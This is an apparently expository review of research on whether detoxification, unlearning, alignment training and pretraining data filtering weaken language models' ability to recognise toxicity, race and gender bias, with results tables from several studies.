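### Training that changes the representation

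Some researchers regard the survival of toxic components as a defect and try to remove them through training. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, REPO. Like DPO, it uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. A small network classifies the activations in the model's last layer, token by token, by which kind of continuation they came from. The model is trained to make this classification impossible while keeping its predictions on the non-toxic text close to those of the original model.

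If REPO worked perfectly, the last layer would respond to an insult as it does to a polite remark. This is much closer to what the blindness argument warns about than anything DPO does. Sepahvand and colleagues compared the toxicity of models trained by each method, before and after brief retraining on ten toxic examples:

| Model and method | Original toxicity | After detoxification | After retraining on toxic examples |
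|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

REPO held up better, though by this measure it differed only in degree. The gap was much wider when the researchers searched for prompts that would bring the toxicity back. These prompts raised toxicity to 0.660 in the DPO version of GPT-2, higher than in the original model, but only to 0.208 in the REPO version.

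These results concern output and how easily toxicity returns. The researchers also measured fluency and general knowledge, and Gemma's MMLU score was 42.2% after REPO, compared with 41.8% before. None of this tests whether the model can still recognise toxic text. In GPT-2 small, REPO raised the perplexity of toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8 and left that of non-toxic ones largely unchanged. This means the model assigns toxic words a lower probability, but it doesn't show whether the model recognises them as toxic, since it would also assign a low probability to an obscure chemical term without classifying it as an insult.

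The last layer may also be the wrong place to check whether the model has lost the ability to recognise toxic text. REPO changes the deeper layers most, so earlier ones might still distinguish an insult from a compliment. We can't infer from the model's toxicity score whether it could use that information to answer a question.

### Knowledge left in the embeddings

One study of factual knowledge, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), did test recognition. The researchers tried to make two models forget 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. Most earlier methods change the neurons inside a model's layers but not the token embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. The researchers suspected that this table preserves some of the knowledge and makes the rest easier to recover.

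A method called EMBER breaks embeddings down into features that small groups of tokens share. "Hogwarts" and "wand" might share a feature related to Harry Potter. EMBER identifies the features that belong to the unwanted topic and subtracts them from the embeddings of the tokens that share them, leaving the rest of each embedding unchanged. After one such edit, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but its reply to a question about the main character in Harry Potter was a request for more context.

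Suslik and colleagues asked each question both as four-option multiple choice, to test whether a model could recognise the right answer, and as an open question, to test whether it could produce one. They combined EMBER with two earlier methods, RMU and CRISP, and with SNMF, which edits neurons using a similar breakdown into features. They also retrained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the topic to see how much knowledge came back.

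| Method | Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | Gemma-2-2B, open | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, open | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73.3% | 52.3% | 84.4% | 67.1% | – |
| RMU | 43.4% | 7.3% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9% | 12.0% | 22.2% | 8.1% | 47% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 2.1% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 10.1% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 52% |
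| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7% | 9.7% | 29.1% | 6.7% | 35% |

Guessing gets 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so raw scores for recognising answers and producing them aren't directly comparable. After RMU, Gemma kept 38% of its above-chance accuracy at recognising answers, but only 14% at producing them. Adding EMBER lowered recognition to 10% and raised production to 23%. Because the two can move in opposite directions, a model's failure to produce answers about a topic is a poor guide to whether it would recognise them.

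Failing a recognition test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. After RMU, Llama did no better than guessing, but a little retraining brought it back to 70%. The retraining paragraphs may have taught it some of the answers afresh, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same retraining brought the version with SNMF and EMBER only to 35%. A model that scores at chance on a test of sexism might likewise have kept most of what it knew.

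The last row of the table is the best evidence here that erasure can damage recognition itself. Llama's accuracy fell almost to chance and stayed low after retraining. But the ability to recognise a fact about Harry Potter is easier to isolate than the ability to recognise unfairness towards Anna. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of a model's vocabulary for each topic, and the incoherent replies it causes mostly involve words like "Hogwarts" that are rarely used elsewhere. Words such as "she" and "Anna" appear in texts on every subject, so an edit that removed gender from them would be much harder to contain.

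## Does training against racial bias make a model less able to see race?

Training a model not to write insults seems to leave much of its knowledge about them in place. Racial bias could be different, because a model can avoid sounding racist by keeping race out of its answers. Sun and colleagues argue that alignment training makes models less likely to notice race, and that this worsens one kind of bias.

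### Explicit and implicit bias

Implicit bias is the kind that gets worse. Psychologists use this term for associations that show up in indirect tasks, and explicit bias for attitudes people report when asked directly. In the best-known indirect task, the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Many people who say they favour racial equality still sort faster when negative words share a key with words associated with a marginalised group.

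Researchers disagree about what the test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes an older view that the associations are hidden personal attitudes, and a newer view that people absorb them from whatever occurs together in their surroundings, whether or not they agree with them. The newer view applies easily to language models, which learn from which words occur together in text.

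In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the test into a prompt, giving a model a list of words and asking it to write one of two labels after each. On one list, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight negative ones. Yet it looked almost unbiased on standard tests. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people in everyday situations, it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions that gave too little information. Across eight aligned models, they found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

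Biased word pairings don't necessarily lead to unfair treatment, so the researchers also asked the models to make decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then chose who should lead a management workshop and who should lead a wedding workshop. It tended to give the management workshop to Ben, although it overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. The biases in decisions were generally weaker than those in word pairs.

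### Llama 3 before and after alignment training

All eight of those models had already been through alignment training, so the results couldn't show what the training had contributed. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining, one with alignment training and one without. They wrote 9,232 prompts in closely matched pairs. In the implicit prompt of each pair, they asked the model to assign "black" and "white" to two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", using each label once. In the explicit prompt, they asked how far the model agreed that one colour word was more related to grenades and the other to walkmans. The word pairs covered three stereotypes linking Black people with negative qualities, guilt and weapons.

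| Type of bias | Before alignment training | After alignment training | Score of an unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (agrees with the stereotype) | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit (pairs "black" with the negative word) | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The aligned model usually rejected the stereotype when a prompt stated it, but reproduced it nearly every time when prompted only for word pairs.

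Two variations suggest that this happens because the aligned model treats "black" in these prompts as a colour unless the context indicates otherwise. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model's implicit score fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased 50%. When they kept the words but told the model to consider them "purely as colors", the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no instruction.

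Alignment training may have raised the score from 64.1% to 91.4% partly by making the model express an existing association more consistently. A model without alignment training hasn't learned to follow instructions well, and erratic answers pull any preference towards 50%. Alignment training also teaches a model many things besides avoiding racism, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

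### Race or colour?

Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. They ran an implicit prompt and saved the activation for "black" or "white". Then they asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activation with the saved one. If the saved activation carries a racial meaning, the model should become more likely to answer "race".

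The race-blind score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers the activations came from. For example, if patching raises "color" by 10 percentage points and lowers "race" by 9, the score is 0.19. A positive score means that patching favoured "color" over "race", and a negative score means the reverse.

| Model and type of prompt | "Black" and "white" | Names | "Black" and "white", described as colours |
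|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | −0.345 | 0.189 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | −0.334 | 0.096 |
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.038 | −0.022 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.042 | −0.030 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" scored the same in implicit prompts as in prompts that described them as colours. The scores for the two kinds of prompt also followed nearly the same pattern from layer to layer, with a correlation of 0.94.

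But names pushed the aligned model much further towards "race" than they pushed the base model (−0.345 against −0.038). That would be impossible if alignment training had destroyed the concept. The aligned model can still recognise race from a name, but it doesn't apply the concept to a word with another possible meaning. This is evidence for the weak version of the blindness argument and against the strong one, at least for this model and this kind of training.

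Even the claim that alignment training reduced the model's awareness of race is less well supported than it appears. The base model's scores are all close to zero, and a name like DeShawn scores about the same as "black" described as a colour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model represents both meanings, race and colour. But the base model may also respond weakly to questions in this format, in which case its scores are poor evidence of how it represents race.

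A second method, SelfIE, has a model describe its own activations in words, which avoids forcing a choice between two answers. On implicit prompts, the average number of race-related descriptions fell from 96 in the base model to 25 in the aligned one. However, the aligned model writes its own descriptions, and if it has learned to avoid the subject of race, it might leave race out even if its activations haven't changed. The number also fell on explicit prompts, from 130 to 52, which would fit such avoidance. But some of the aligned model's descriptions were openly racist, so it didn't avoid the subject consistently. A probe trained on each model's activations would give better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's own descriptions.

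The patching experiment also used a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Its aligned version agreed with explicit stereotypes 61.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the 70B version. So the model that Sun and colleagues examined most closely doesn't seem unbiased when asked directly.

### Is reading "black" as a colour racial bias?

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the speaker claims to have meant no harm. They take this principle from research on colour-blindness, the practice of playing down race or avoiding any mention of it. The research they cite finds that colour-blindness can produce subtler biases in people's decisions, but Sun and colleagues caution that people may overlook race for different reasons than a model does.

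The definition makes most sense for the words about guilt. "Convict" and "perpetrator" describe people, so a reader who sees "black" next to them will probably think of race, however the pairing arose. It makes less sense for grenades and revolvers, which are often dark in colour. English also uses "black" for bad things in phrases with no obvious connection to race, such as "a black mood". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the models link the colour itself with negative concepts, and that nobody yet understands why.

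Their scoring counts a response towards the 93.6% even if the prompt says to treat the words purely as colours and the model obeys and pairs "black" with "awful". Bai and colleagues found the strongest racial associations with the word "black" and smaller ones with African names. Some of what these tests measure is therefore probably colour symbolism.

This matters because the blindness argument depends on cases where a competent reader would recognise race and the model doesn't. If "black" in a list of words really does mean a colour, the model isn't missing anything. A better test would use sentences in which the word clearly refers to people but the model could still misread it, such as a memo that says "the blacks in accounts never hit their targets". But a sentence that clear might be enough for the aligned model to recognise race, as the names were.

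### Making the model notice race

If the aligned model is biased because it fails to represent race, making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the same words' activations in the implicit prompts. This steering reduced implicit bias in Llama 3 8B from 97.3% to 71.2%. An unbiased model would score 50%, so steering removed a little more than half of the excess bias. Replacing activations in the early layers worked best, and replacing them after layer 18 did almost nothing.

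This is stronger evidence than the patching scores because it changes the model's behaviour. It is also the reverse of erasure, since it adds the concept of race. But Sun and colleagues don't report a control, such as inserting activations from "Color: black and white" or from an unrelated sentence. Any change that disrupts a model's answers could push a score of 97.3% towards 50%, and a disruption in the early layers can spread through more layers.

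They also fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of 431 sentence pairs written by GPT-4o. In one pair, the input says that people sometimes see black and white differently in discussions about leadership, and the desired output says that Black and White leaders face different expectations because of "societal biases". Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Training only the later layers reduced it to 58.7%.

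The examples taught the model that "black" and "white" can refer to race, but many also seem to have taught it that society treats Black people unfairly, which comes close to teaching the fair answer directly. Fine-tuning another copy on neutral statements about race, such as census figures, could separate the two effects. If that copy's bias fell as much, awareness of race would be the more likely cause.

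The fine-tuned model also became less biased on explicit prompts and on the BBQ questions about Black and White people. But it more often wrote something positive and relevant without answering the question, even when the prompt gave enough information to answer.

| Layers trained | Explicit bias | Bias on BBQ | Responses with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
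| Late | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Responses with no answer aren't counted as biased, so they can lower the bias score without making the model fairer. Training the late layers lowered the BBQ bias score by only 5.8 points, and the extra non-answers could account for the whole drop. Training the early layers lowered the score much more and produced few non-answers, so non-answers can't explain that improvement.

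Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race reduces bias by activating the model's safety guardrails, the habits it learned in alignment training for avoiding racist output, and that these stay off when the model reads "black" as a colour. This is a hypothesis, because none of their experiments measures whether the guardrails are active. A simpler possibility is that "Black" as a word for people has less negative associations in the training text than "black" as a colour, so changing the meaning would change the answer even if safety training played no part.

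Repeating the steering on the base model would help decide between these explanations, because that model has no alignment training and so lacks the guardrails that come from it. If inserting race reduced the base model's bias just as much, the guardrails would probably not be the reason. Researchers could also check whether inserting race moves the aligned model's activations along the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found.

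### Bias without ambiguity, and the effect of reasoning

Overlooking the group can't be the whole explanation for implicit bias, because models show it even when the group is obvious. Apsel and Jones ran the word-pairing test from Bai and colleagues on newer models. Their score adds together the share of each category's words that the model pairs with the stereotyped group, then subtracts 1. A model that gives "Ben" to every career word and "Julia" to every family word scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a model with no preference scores around 0. GPT-4.1 scored 0.989 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.995.

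Both models surely know that "Ben" is usually a man's name and "Julia" a woman's, and neither name is a colour, so the step they miss must come later. They may not recognise that matching gender with careers is a stereotype, or they may recognise the stereotype and follow it anyway because the instructions ask for a quick pairing.

Apsel and Jones tested whether giving models time to reason would make a difference. Reasoning here means that a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They ran 15 stereotypes 50 times each, with and without reasoning, and averaged the scores:

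| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the cleanest of these, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, its score on the stereotype linking Black people with guilt fell from 0.978 to 0.160. Reasoning doesn't give a model new knowledge about race, so Claude must already have had whatever it needed to avoid the stereotype. The GPT comparison is between two models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, which may differ in other ways too.

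The Llama result is hardly a test of reasoning. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning setting, so the researchers added "let's think step by step" to the prompt, but they left in an instruction not to include any additional text, which gave the model nowhere to write its steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash does have a reasoning setting, and its average bias barely changed, although its age bias fell from 0.868 to 0.104.

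Reasoning had the least effect on the test that used "light" and "dark" for skin tone. Averaged over all four model families, the score was 0.993 without reasoning and 0.991 with it, while the score for guilt fell from 0.990 to 0.560. Apsel and Jones suggest that "light" and "dark" have strong meanings unrelated to people, whereas "Black" next to words about crime has few other interpretations. This supports Sun and colleagues' idea that ambiguity keeps a model from noticing race, and suggests that extra reasoning may not overcome it. The second-smallest effect was for "fat" and "thin", which Apsel and Jones explain in the same way. That example is weaker because the average score for weight was already slightly below zero without reasoning. The average also combines opposite changes, since GPT's score rose from −0.219 to 0.189 and Claude's fell from −0.131 to −0.719.

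A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some words are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "peace". The models paired such words with positive and negative terms in the expected way, and reasoning made no significant difference. So reasoning seems to reduce only the associations that alignment training discourages. That fits a guardrail that depends on recognising the subject, though Apsel and Jones couldn't look inside the models and didn't analyse the reasoning text. They also acknowledge that the models with reasoning may only have become better at this particular test.

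### Questions where groups really do differ

Ignoring race can also make a model wrong about plain facts. In January 2025, when Wang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes, its first suggestion was Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor.

They call the missing ability difference awareness. Like Sun and colleagues, they draw on research about racial colour-blindness in people, particularly the argument that ignoring past discrimination makes it easier to blame a group's disadvantages on the group itself. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating every group alike. A model blind to race could therefore do very well on most of them.

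The researchers wrote 16,000 questions to measure this ability, in eight sets of 2,000. Four sets cover facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum because of persecution in a particular country. Answers in the other four depend on a value the researchers state, for instance that an insult does more harm when it reinforces a stereotype. One question in these sets is whether a member of the Lakota tribe or a White American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

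In half of the questions in each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. A second score, contextual awareness, is lower when a model distinguishes between groups it should treat the same. Suppose each half has 1,000 questions, and a model gets 600 right in the first half and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the second. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Guessing gives about a third on both.

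Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two existing fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. Models with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. The researchers think difference awareness depends more on alignment training.

The instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in three large models, especially on questions about values rather than facts. One instruction tells the model to answer as if all protected characteristics had been removed from the question. A model that follows it can't identify which group an insult harms more, because it has to ignore which groups the question mentions. The questions about values have another problem, since a model might recognise a stereotype and still answer that it doesn't make an insult worse.

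One of their results counts against the idea that alignment training makes models less able to tell groups apart. For five of the ten models, they could also test a base version without instruction tuning or alignment training, and both scores were higher after training. Some of the gain may have come from better handling of multiple-choice questions, but if training had seriously damaged that ability, difference awareness should have fallen. The result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings, because the questions here name the groups explicitly, and the aligned Llama model in Sun's study had trouble only when the prompt left the meaning of "black" ambiguous.

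### Noticing race and discarding the evidence

Alignment training can also cause trouble when a model does notice race. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested this with a game in which a model has to decide how far to trust someone. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to work out which urn is in use. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model has to estimate that rate.

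Suppose that 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, 70% of those in the blue urn are blue, and both urns are equally likely. If a participant who is right 80% of the time reports a red chip, the probability of the red urn should rise from 50% to 62%. If the model estimates the participant's reliability at 50%, the report provides no information and the probability stays at 50%.

The researchers kept the urns, chips and reports the same and changed only the participant's description. The gap was largest in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It set the reliability at exactly 0.50 for 46% of Black participants and 9% of white ones. When it did assess a participant, it trusted Black ones slightly more (0.85 against 0.81). Across all sessions, it gave Black participants an average reliability of 0.69 and white ones 0.78. Auditors often drop sessions without an assessment, and here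 that would lead them to conclude that the model slightly favours Black people. Arnold and colleagues call this loss of information invisibilization.

Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort discarded 47% of reports from white participants and 35% of those from Black participants. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three quarters of the reports from both groups. Claude Opus 5 discarded none, and trusted Black participants slightly more. So the effect can be large, but alignment training doesn't always produce it.

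Luna seems to notice race in this game. In one session with a Black professor, it explained that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession", then set the reliability at 50%. It recognised the attribute it wasn't supposed to use, but it also discarded the man's evidence. We should be careful with these explanations, however, because models gave much the same reasons for very different numbers.

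More reasoning made this problem worse in Luna, although it had greatly reduced Claude's bias in the word-pairing test. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high widened the racial gap in discarded reports from 21 points to 39. The difference may be because reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply a rule against using race. Applying that rule leads to a fair answer in the word-pairing test, but the easiest way to apply it in the urn game is to ignore the person.

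Instructions didn't help either. At low effort, a warning that reports were sometimes inaccurate raised the share Luna discarded from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna discarded most reports from every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked better. The researchers scored the models' estimates over 12 rounds and revealed after each round whether the report was true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust had shrunk to less than 0.02 in four of the five configurations.

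The models also seemed to respond more to particular words than to the groups they refer to. When a model discarded a report from a "Black" participant in English, its explanation mentioned that identity 65% of the time. In Spanish, the explanations never mentioned "negro", but they mentioned "afrodescendiente" in 70% of such cases. If alignment training makes a model cautious about certain words, the model could miss race in a list that contains "black" and overreact to it in a sentence about "a Black participant". In both cases, the model would still have the concept of race but misjudge when it matters. So far, though, researchers have found the two errors in different models, and Arnold and colleagues have only behavioural evidence.

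## What does a model lose if it never learns the concept?

Erasure and alignment training both begin with a model that has already learned the concept, so their results are hard to interpret. An edited model may still hold a copy of the concept, or may fail only because its later layers weren't trained on edited activations. Filtering the relevant text out of the training data avoids both problems, because the concept is weak from the start and every layer learns from the same text.

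Filtering removes documents rather than concepts, so it always misses some text about the concept and discards unrelated information. The main experiments filter for toxicity, not race or gender. It would be very hard to train a model on text without gender because names and pronouns are so common.

### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4, a collection of web pages from 2019. They used Perspective API, an automated tool, to score each document from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be toxic (profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening), and discarded those above a threshold. The loosest threshold, 0.95, removed 2% of the text, and the strictest, 0.3, removed 39%. They also tried an inverse filter, which discarded the documents least likely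 to be toxic.

The researchers measured toxic generation by giving the models prompts that tend to provoke abuse and rating the responses with Perspective API. They measured toxicity identification by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples from three datasets of offensive and hateful text, then testing it on new examples.

The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text and were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The model with the inverse filter was the best at identifying it on every dataset. The weak version of the blindness argument predicts this result, which is more striking because the filtered models did worse even after all the models were fine-tuned on labelled examples from the same datasets.

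But the filtered models also got worse at answering questions that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed | Training text kept | Change in average question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
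| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may have done worse because they had less text to learn from, but the kind of text matters too. Another of their filters, which keeps text that resembles Wikipedia and books, discarded 54% of C4 and still raised the average by 0.7%. A toxicity filter, by contrast, removes some high-quality text. Documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as usual and tended to be of higher quality, perhaps because books contain both careful prose and a good deal of swearing and sex.

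Scores for identifying toxicity and answering questions mostly rose and fell together. The inverse filter improved both, as did the quality filter, which doesn't target toxicity. So these results don't establish that filtering harms the recognition of toxicity in particular.

### Adding toxic text

Li and colleagues studied the effect of adding toxic text to the training data. After a toy experiment in which rare features were more entangled than common ones, they trained versions of the language model Olmo-1B on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they chose because its text is almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. At each level, they trained two models with different random seeds.

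The toxicity detection test used statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless remarks about minority groups. Each model answered yes or no after seeing four examples. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan in the training data rose. General ability hardly changed, and the average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. On MMLU, models trained on the same total amount of text scored 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% with 20% 4chan data. These results suggest more strongly than the filtering results do that exposure to toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity in particular.

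The researchers then compared the internals of a model trained without 4chan data and one trained with 25% 4chan data. They trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 4chan data (p = 0.0002), with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18. Li and colleagues don't state a unit, but it must be percentage points, since an accuracy expressed as a fraction can't rise by more than 1. The gain is about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 17 more correct answers on the 1,792 held-out test statements.

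The difference is statistically significant but small. The test compares heads within two models, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone trained the models again. The interval and the p-value also seem inconsistent, because with hundreds of heads, an interval that far from zero would normally come with a much smaller p-value.

The model trained only on C4 evidently encoded toxicity nearly as well as the one also trained on billions of tokens of 4chan, so leaving out the forum didn't prevent the model from learning the concept. Li and colleagues emphasize the best heads more than the average because the model trained with 4chan had more heads with very accurate probes, and their steering method acts only on the heads with the most accurate probes.

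They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, which they found with a different dataset. About 6 were toxic for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the other. Both lists also include words that name a group, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second. The directions may therefore partly track whom a text is about instead of whether it is abusive. That would still help a probe on data where most abuse targets minorities.

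### Does a better representation make toxicity easier to remove?

Li and colleagues expected a model with a clearer representation of toxicity to be easier to steer away from it. They steered 30 attention heads at three strengths and scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss in this table measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Steering | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, with 10% 4chan |
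|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the other model under strong steering, with a much smaller increase in loss. Alignment training with DPO also worked better on it, leaving its toxicity at 27.45, compared with 38.86 for the other model. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

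These scores come from prompts based on ToxiGen, and the advantage was much smaller on a second set of prompts. On that second set, the model trained on C4 alone reached a toxicity of 13.33 with a loss of 2.88 under strong steering, while the model trained with 4chan reached 14.28 with a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, which is nearly the same trade-off. Strong steering also raised the loss of the model trained with 4chan more than twice as much as it raised the loss of the C4-only model. That is surprising if the 4chan model's toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts, although the same steering setting may push the two models by different amounts.

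These results concern what the models express. The only evidence about what they recognize is the detection test, which used a small model, Olmo-1B, that scored only 6 to 8 points above guessing on MMLU. A much larger model's trillions of training tokens would already include a lot of abuse and discussion of abuse from ordinary web pages, so adding one forum might make little difference. Li and colleagues advise developers to determine how much to add by experiment.

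4chan is also an extreme source, with its own slang and politics. Adding it teaches a model how people argue informally as well as how they insult each other. Adding the same amount of text from a politer forum would have helped separate these effects, but the researchers don't report such a control. It is also unclear whether training on 4chan would teach a model to detect a problem in the memo about Anna, which contains no insult.

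### Does knowing the stereotype help?

The problem in Anna's memo depends on a stereotype about women and technical skill. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested whether learning to detect stereotypes helps a model detect bias. Three annotators labelled 5,012 sentences for both. A stereotype was a belief about what members of a group are like, and bias was unfair treatment of a person, group or idea. "Women don't know how to drive" counted as a stereotype but not as bias. Many readers would probably dispute that, and the annotators agreed less often about bias than about stereotypes.

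The researchers trained six models to detect bias alone, then trained the same models to detect bias and stereotypes together. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Joint training raised the score for bias in five of the six models. The score of the best model, RoBERTa-large, rose from 0.741 to 0.774, while Gemma-7B's fell slightly, from 0.741 to 0.734.

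Perhaps any second task would have helped. To check, Tomar and colleagues paired bias detection with sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. They did this on another dataset, where they had also tried pairing it with stereotype detection:

| Model | Bias alone | Bias and sentiment | Bias and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
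| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
| BERT-large | 0.581 | 0.622 | 0.641 |

Learning about stereotypes helped most in all three models, but learning about sentiment, which has no special connection to social groups, produced 45% to 76% of the same gain. The researchers point out that this dataset contains a lot of hate speech, so a model that detects negative tone will also detect some of the bias. They attribute their main result to the connection between bias and stereotypes, but that seems to explain only part of the improvement.

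The experiment supports the claim that knowledge of stereotypes helps a model to recognise bias, but it doesn't show that a model without that knowledge would fail. It added such knowledge, whereas filtering removes text, and even the models trained on bias alone had presumably learned many stereotypes in pretraining.

### Whose text does a filter remove?

A toxicity filter could also weaken a model's concept of a group by accident, if it discarded much of what people write about that group. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured this by running seven filters on samples of web text from 2024. They identified named people, looked up their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from post-colonial countries as well as minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The table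 gives four of the filters:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list from the original C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to a collection of popular web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The filters that target harmful text affect women most. The quality filter in the last row removed far more text and affected men more. Stranisci and Hardmeier see the extra loss of women as a serious representation problem, and it may also be a fairness problem. But women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list is applied, a drop much too small to erase the concept of a woman from a model.

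The filters may do more damage to the concept of bias. The most common matches for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "blacks", so filtering with it would remove sentences from a history of slavery along with racist abuse. The list also matched "married to". Different filters also remove different sentences. The profanity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another toxicity classifier had flagged. Two developers could both say they had filtered out toxic text and still end up with models that have learned about different kinds of prejudice. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train any models, however, so they can't say how much this matters. They also counted only named people, not general references to groups, such as "immigrants".

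### When losing the knowledge is the aim

Developers who filter out weapons information want the outcome the blindness argument warns about. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained one model on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered examples.

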